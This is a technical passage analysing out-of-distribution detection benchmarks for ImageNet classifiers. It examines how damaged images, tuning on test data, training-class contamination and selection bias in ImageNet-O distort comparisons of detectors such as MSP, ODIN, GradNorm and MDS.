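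Yang and colleagues measured this for other detectors. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly classified images the detector also rejected.

| Correctly classified images rejected (%) | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| MLS | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy score | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |

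On ordinary photographs, MLS and MSP reject the same share of correctly classified images. On correctly classified renditions in ImageNet-R, MLS rejects 16.8 percentage points more than MSP. Misclassification can't explain that difference, so logit scores really are more sensitive to style. This probably applies to ODIN as well, because without its perturbation step ODIN ranks images almost as MLS does. It doesn't carry over to GradNorm, whose score depends on the total size of the features rather than on the largest logit. MSP also rejects renditions at more than twice the rate of ordinary photographs, perhaps because the classifier is often less confident about a rendition even when its answer is right.

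## How much of the failure comes from faults in the test sets?

Faults in the test sets could also widen the gap between far-OOD and near-OOD scores. In the older CIFAR experiments, damaged images and tuning on the test data made far-OOD scores too high. On ImageNet, some OOD sets contain images of the training classes, which lowers the measured scores. SSB-hard is among the worst affected.

### Damaged images and tuning on the test data

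ODIN's original test sets included shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, known as LSUN-R and TIN-R. Zhang and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Tack and colleagues, left them out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Such artifacts typically appear when software shrinks a photograph by discarding pixels without first averaging neighbouring ones. This leaves jagged edges and abrupt jumps in brightness, which a detector can pick up regardless of what the image shows.

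In Liang and colleagues' experiment with 80 CIFAR-100 classes, ODIN beat MSP by 14.9 points on the shrunken Tiny ImageNet images (TIN-R). In OpenOOD, which uses Tiny ImageNet without the damaged copies, ODIN trails MSP by 0.4 points on the near sets for CIFAR-100. Both tests use Tiny ImageNet photographs, so the artifacts in TIN-R probably account for much of ODIN's original lead. But the networks and tuning also differ, and OpenOOD's figure includes CIFAR-10 images.

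Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN's temperature and step size separately for each OOD set, using images from that set. The values they tried included a temperature of 1 and a step size of zero, which together make ODIN identical to MSP, so the tuned ODIN could hardly do worse than MSP. The original experiments were therefore unlikely to reveal the kind of deficit later seen in OpenOOD.

Tuning a detector separately on each OOD set inflates its average gain. Suppose the input step raises AUROC by 4 points on one set and lowers it by 4 on another. Separate tuning uses the step only on the first set, for an average gain of 2 points. A real detector needs one setting for both, since nobody knows in advance which images it will receive, so its average gain is zero.

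The size of this effect varied. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on shrunken LSUN images, ODIN with Liang and colleagues' tuning scored 20.9 points higher than MSP. With Hsu and colleagues' rule, which uses no OOD images, it still scored 14.8 points higher. For a CIFAR-10 network, ODIN with the same rule scored lower than MSP on most test sets.

Zhang and colleagues list Generalized ODIN among the methods tuned on test samples, although it chooses its step size using only ID images. They also found that several of the hundred-odd papers they reviewed used unrealistic or problematic data, and that evaluation remained inconsistent after the first version of OpenOOD came out. Version 1.5 avoids both the damaged images and the tuning on test data. These faults help explain why the original far scores were so high, but they can't explain why ODIN, GradNorm and MDS score below MSP on OpenOOD's near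 sets.

### Training classes in the OOD sets

ID contamination can arise in two ways. Sometimes a whole OOD class belongs to an ImageNet-1K class, as "rainbow lorikeet" in the Semantic Shift Benchmark belongs to "lorikeet". In other cases the class is new, but the photograph also contains an object from an ImageNet-1K class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found plates in photographs of table knives, and zebras among the striped patterns in Textures.

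Comparing class names misses some cases of the first kind too. For example, images labeled with WordNet's "police dog" class mostly show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets. After excluding unclear images, they found an ImageNet-1K class in 41.6% of the SSB-hard sample and 53.4% of the sample from the Easy split of the same benchmark. The share was lower in OpenOOD's far sets, at 25.6% for Textures, 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants. Removing four pattern categories that match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", reduced the Textures share only to 20.0%.

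They then tested detectors on the samples before and after removing the contaminated and unclear images. The table gives FPR@95 for a ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Species is the main source of NINCO's classes.

| OOD set | Share showing an ID class (%) | MSP, before → after | MDS, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 58.3 → 35.9 | 55.3 → 28.8 |
| Species | 57.0 | 63.5 → 40.1 | 57.8 → 29.1 |
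| Textures | 25.6 | 51.2 → 38.5 | 32.0 → 18.1 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 32.0 → 30.2 | 15.5 → 14.4 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 18.0 → 16.2 | 3.0 → 1.8 |

Cleaning a test set has the largest effect where contamination is worst, and on Places and Species it helps MDS more than MSP. The difference was larger with a vision transformer, where cleaning Species lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for MDS. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were images that actually contained an ImageNet object.

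A contaminated test set can therefore lower a network's score for a correct prediction. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for MSP to accept the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 was scored as successful because it wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey" with such low confidence that MSP flagged the image.

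### How much could contamination lower a score?

Suppose a share p of the OOD images score exactly like ID images. A contaminated image is then equally likely to rank above or below a random ID image, so its AUROC is 50%. If A is the AUROC on the clean images, the measured value is

AUROC = (1 − p) · A + p/2.

For SSB-hard, p is 0.416, so even a detector that separated the clean images perfectly would score only 0.584 + 0.208 = 79.2%. A measured AUROC of 72% would imply that A = (0.72 − 0.208)/0.584 = 87.7%, so contamination would have lowered the detector's score by almost 16 points.

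Contamination also lowers the far scores, mainly through Textures. On ImageNet-1K, MSP's near and far averages are 9.2 points apart. If MSP scores 72% on SSB-hard and its far average, 85.2%, on each far set, correcting every contaminated set with the formula would raise the near average by about 8 points and the far average by about 5. That would leave a gap of about 6 points, so even under these assumptions, contamination explains only about a third of the original gap.

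### Do contaminated images score like familiar ones?

If the assumption holds, the formula limits AUROC to at most 1 − p/2. The next table compares this limit with the highest AUROC among the 21 detectors in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for EVA02-L. All figures are percentages.

| OOD set | Ceiling | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 70.3 | 84.9 | 94.6 |
| SSB, Easy split | 73.3 | 81.5 | 92.1 |
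| SSB-hard | 79.2 | 78.3 | 92.7 |
| Textures | 87.2 | 91.2 | 94.1 |

On SSB-hard, EVA02-L reaches 92.7% with ViM, 13.5 points above the ceiling, so contaminated images can't all score like ID images. Because the audit covered only a few hundred images, the estimated contamination rate could be off by about five points, but that would move the ceiling by only 2.5 points.

A more general formula replaces the 50% with C, the AUROC on the contaminated images:

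AUROC = (1 − p) · A + p · C.

Even if ViM with EVA02-L perfectly separated every clean SSB-hard image from the ID images, it would have to rank a contaminated image as more unusual than an ordinary ID image at least 82% of the time.

One possible explanation is that EVA02-L was trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's classes, before its final training on ImageNet-1K. In that earlier stage, "rainbow lorikeet" and "lorikeet" were separate labels, and the training images may have included the test photographs. The network could have learned to represent the two classes differently, so that a detector still scores a rainbow lorikeet as unusual. The benchmark would count this as a success even though the bird belongs to an ImageNet-1K class.

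Pre-training can't be the only explanation, because the ResNet-50 in the table was trained only on ImageNet-1K and still exceeds the ceiling on three of the four sets. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also exceed it on SSB-hard, with 83.7% and 85.5%. Their training data may contain some of the same photographs, but neither was trained on the ImageNet-21K labels.

A detector can also fail to flag a class as unfamiliar even when its model learned that class during pre-training. A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K labelled 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. But when Bitterwolf and colleagues ran MDS on a pre-trained transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, it accepted 98% of the fur seals as ID. They also found no substantial difference in how much pre-training helped between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't.

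A simpler explanation is that many contaminated images are unusual examples of their class. The familiar object may be small, partly hidden or in the background, whereas most ImageNet photographs show it prominently. The classifier is then less confident, and the detector gives the image a score between those of familiar and unfamiliar images.

The before-and-after results for SSB-hard support this, although the figures for the full sample seem to be mislabelled. For MSP on the pre-trained ConvNeXt-B, Bitterwolf and colleagues list an FPR@95 of 51.0% on the cleaned sample and 77.1% on the full sample. The cleaned sample contains 208 of the 400 images, so even if MSP accepted all 192 removed images, the rate for the full sample would be only 74.5%. The values listed for the full sample correspond to whole numbers of images out of 192, so they probably describe only the removed images.

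On this reading, MSP accepts 77.1% of the removed images, compared with 95% of ordinary ID images and 51.0% of clean OOD images. With a vision transformer pre-trained on captioned images instead of ImageNet-21K, it accepts 77.6% of the removed images. Judging by the published contamination rate, about 44 of the 192 removed images were unclear rather than contaminated. If MSP accepted those 44 at the same rate as clean OOD images, it would accept about 85% of the contaminated ones on the ConvNeXt-B, still below the 95% for ordinary ID images.

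### What remains after cleaning

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also tests EVA02-L on the cleaned samples, again choosing the best detector for each set and measure.

| EVA02-L | AUROC, full set → cleaned | FPR@95, full set → cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| SSB, Easy split | 92.1 → 98.6 | 30.0 → 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 92.7 → 94.4 | 33.1 → 24.0 |
| Textures | 94.1 → 98.3 | 21.2 → 9.7 |
| OpenImage-O | 98.8 → 99.0 | 5.8 → 4.3 |

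On the full sets, the Easy split is no easier than the Hard split by AUROC. After cleaning, FPR@95 is more than three times as high on the Hard split as on the Easy split. The cleaned samples contain only 151 and 208 images, but such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Contamination therefore seems to have hidden much of the effect of class similarity, and the small gap between the splits in earlier experiments may understate that effect.

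Near sets are still harder than most far sets after contaminated images are removed. With EVA02-L, only one of the eleven cleaned samples has a higher FPR@95 than SSB-hard. With ConvNeXt-B and MSP, FPR@95 is 51.0% on clean SSB-hard images, 30.5% on clean images from the Easy split and 30.2% on clean images from OpenImage-O. NINCO, which has no known contamination, gives 47.2% when averaged over its classes.

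### Images chosen to fool a ResNet-50

ImageNet-O, an older test set, has a different fault. Its 2,000 images come from outside ImageNet-1K and were chosen because a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes assigned them to one of those classes with high confidence. MSP measures that same confidence, so a poor MSP score on a similar network is largely a result of the selection.

The toy example of five CIFAR-10 and five CIFAR-100 images shows how strong this effect can be. MSP had an AUROC of 84% on all ten images. If we keep only the two CIFAR-100 images with confidence above 0.7, MSP ranks six of the ten remaining pairs correctly. Its AUROC drops to 60%, although the network and the scoring method are the same.

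In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ImageNet-O is unusually hard for the ResNet-50, whose best AUROC is 79.5% on that set, 7.0 points lower than on NINCO. The gap is at most 3.4 points for the other seven networks, and only 0.9 for EVA02-L. This is consistent with ImageNet-O having been chosen to exploit the errors of one type of network, although stronger networks also score higher on both sets, which limits how large their gap can be.

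ImageNet-O also has ID contamination, at 20.2%, but removing the contaminated images makes little difference. On the pre-trained ConvNeXt-B, cleaning lowers MSP's FPR@95 only from 61.3% to 58.3%. The remaining images were also selected for high confidence, so many of them are hard for MSP too.

This selection should hurt MSP more than scores that rely less on the top probability, so a detector may beat MSP on ImageNet-O because of how the images were chosen. The bias can't explain why ODIN and GradNorm do worse than MSP in OpenOOD v1.5, which doesn't use ImageNet-O and whose near sets weren't selected by a network's confidence.

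### Does contamination explain the deficits against MSP?

On a contaminated set, the measured difference between a detector D and MSP is

(1 − p) · (A_D − A_MSP) + p · (C_D − C_MSP).

If the two detectors do equally well on the contaminated images, the second term is zero and contamination only shrinks the measured difference between them. On SSB-hard, a 5-point deficit on clean images would then appear as 2.9 points.

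Contamination can reverse a ranking only if the detectors treat contaminated images differently. Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 85% on clean images and 50% on contaminated ones, because it correctly treats the contaminated images as familiar. A second detector has AUROCs of 80% and 60%. On SSB-hard, the first would score 70.4% and the second 71.7%, so the better detector would rank lower.

For one pre-trained vision transformer, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the best detector was ViM on the older, contaminated sets but MDS on NINCO. The relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. NINCO also contains different objects, so contamination may not be the only reason the rankings changed.

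Contamination makes MDS's deficit relative to MSP look smaller on the ConvNeXt-B. On the clean SSB-hard images, MDS has an FPR@95 of 63.5%, 12.5 points worse than MSP's. Adding the removed images back gives 73.0% for MDS and 63.5% for MSP, a difference of 9.5 points. If the figures for the Easy split have the same format, the deficit there is 11.2 points on clean images and only 2.5 on the full sample.

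GradNorm trails MSP by an average of 3.1 points on SSB-hard and NINCO, OpenOOD's near sets for ImageNet-1K. Contamination could explain the whole gap only if GradNorm matched MSP on clean images and scored about 15 points below it on contaminated ones. But GradNorm also trails MSP on ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues checked by hand.

In the *WeiPer* results for ViT-B/16, GradNorm trails MSP by 42.5 points on NINCO and 26.0 on SSB-hard. The deficit is larger on NINCO, the clean set, which is the opposite of what we would expect if contamination caused it. Shrinking the NINCO deficit by 41.6% gives 24.8 points, close to the SSB-hard deficit, but this match is only suggestive because the two sets differ in many ways.

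Networks trained on fewer classes provide another test. A photograph of a lorikeet is contamination for a network trained on ImageNet-1K, but OOD for one whose training classes don't include lorikeets. If the familiar objects in SSB-hard are spread evenly over ImageNet's thousand classes, only about 4% of the images are contamination for a network trained on 100 of those classes. With such a network, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports AUROCs on SSB-hard that are 4.8 points below MSP's for ODIN and 10.4 points below for GradNorm. For 4% of the images to cause even the smaller deficit, ODIN's AUROC on those images would have to be more than 100 points below MSP's, which is impossible.

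Contamination might still affect ODIN's results on ImageNet-1K. ODIN leads MSP by 0.9 points on ImageNet-OOD but trails it by 1.3 on OpenOOD's near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. If ODIN kept its 0.9-point lead on the clean images in those sets, it would have to score about 10 points below MSP on SSB-hard's contaminated images to produce the 1.3-point average deficit. No published comparison of ODIN on those images rules this out. But ImageNet-OOD also lacks animals and plants, which could explain the difference just as well. ODIN also trails MSP by 5.3 points on Tiny ImageNet with a CIFAR-10 classifier, even though the OpenOOD team removed the overlapping images there.
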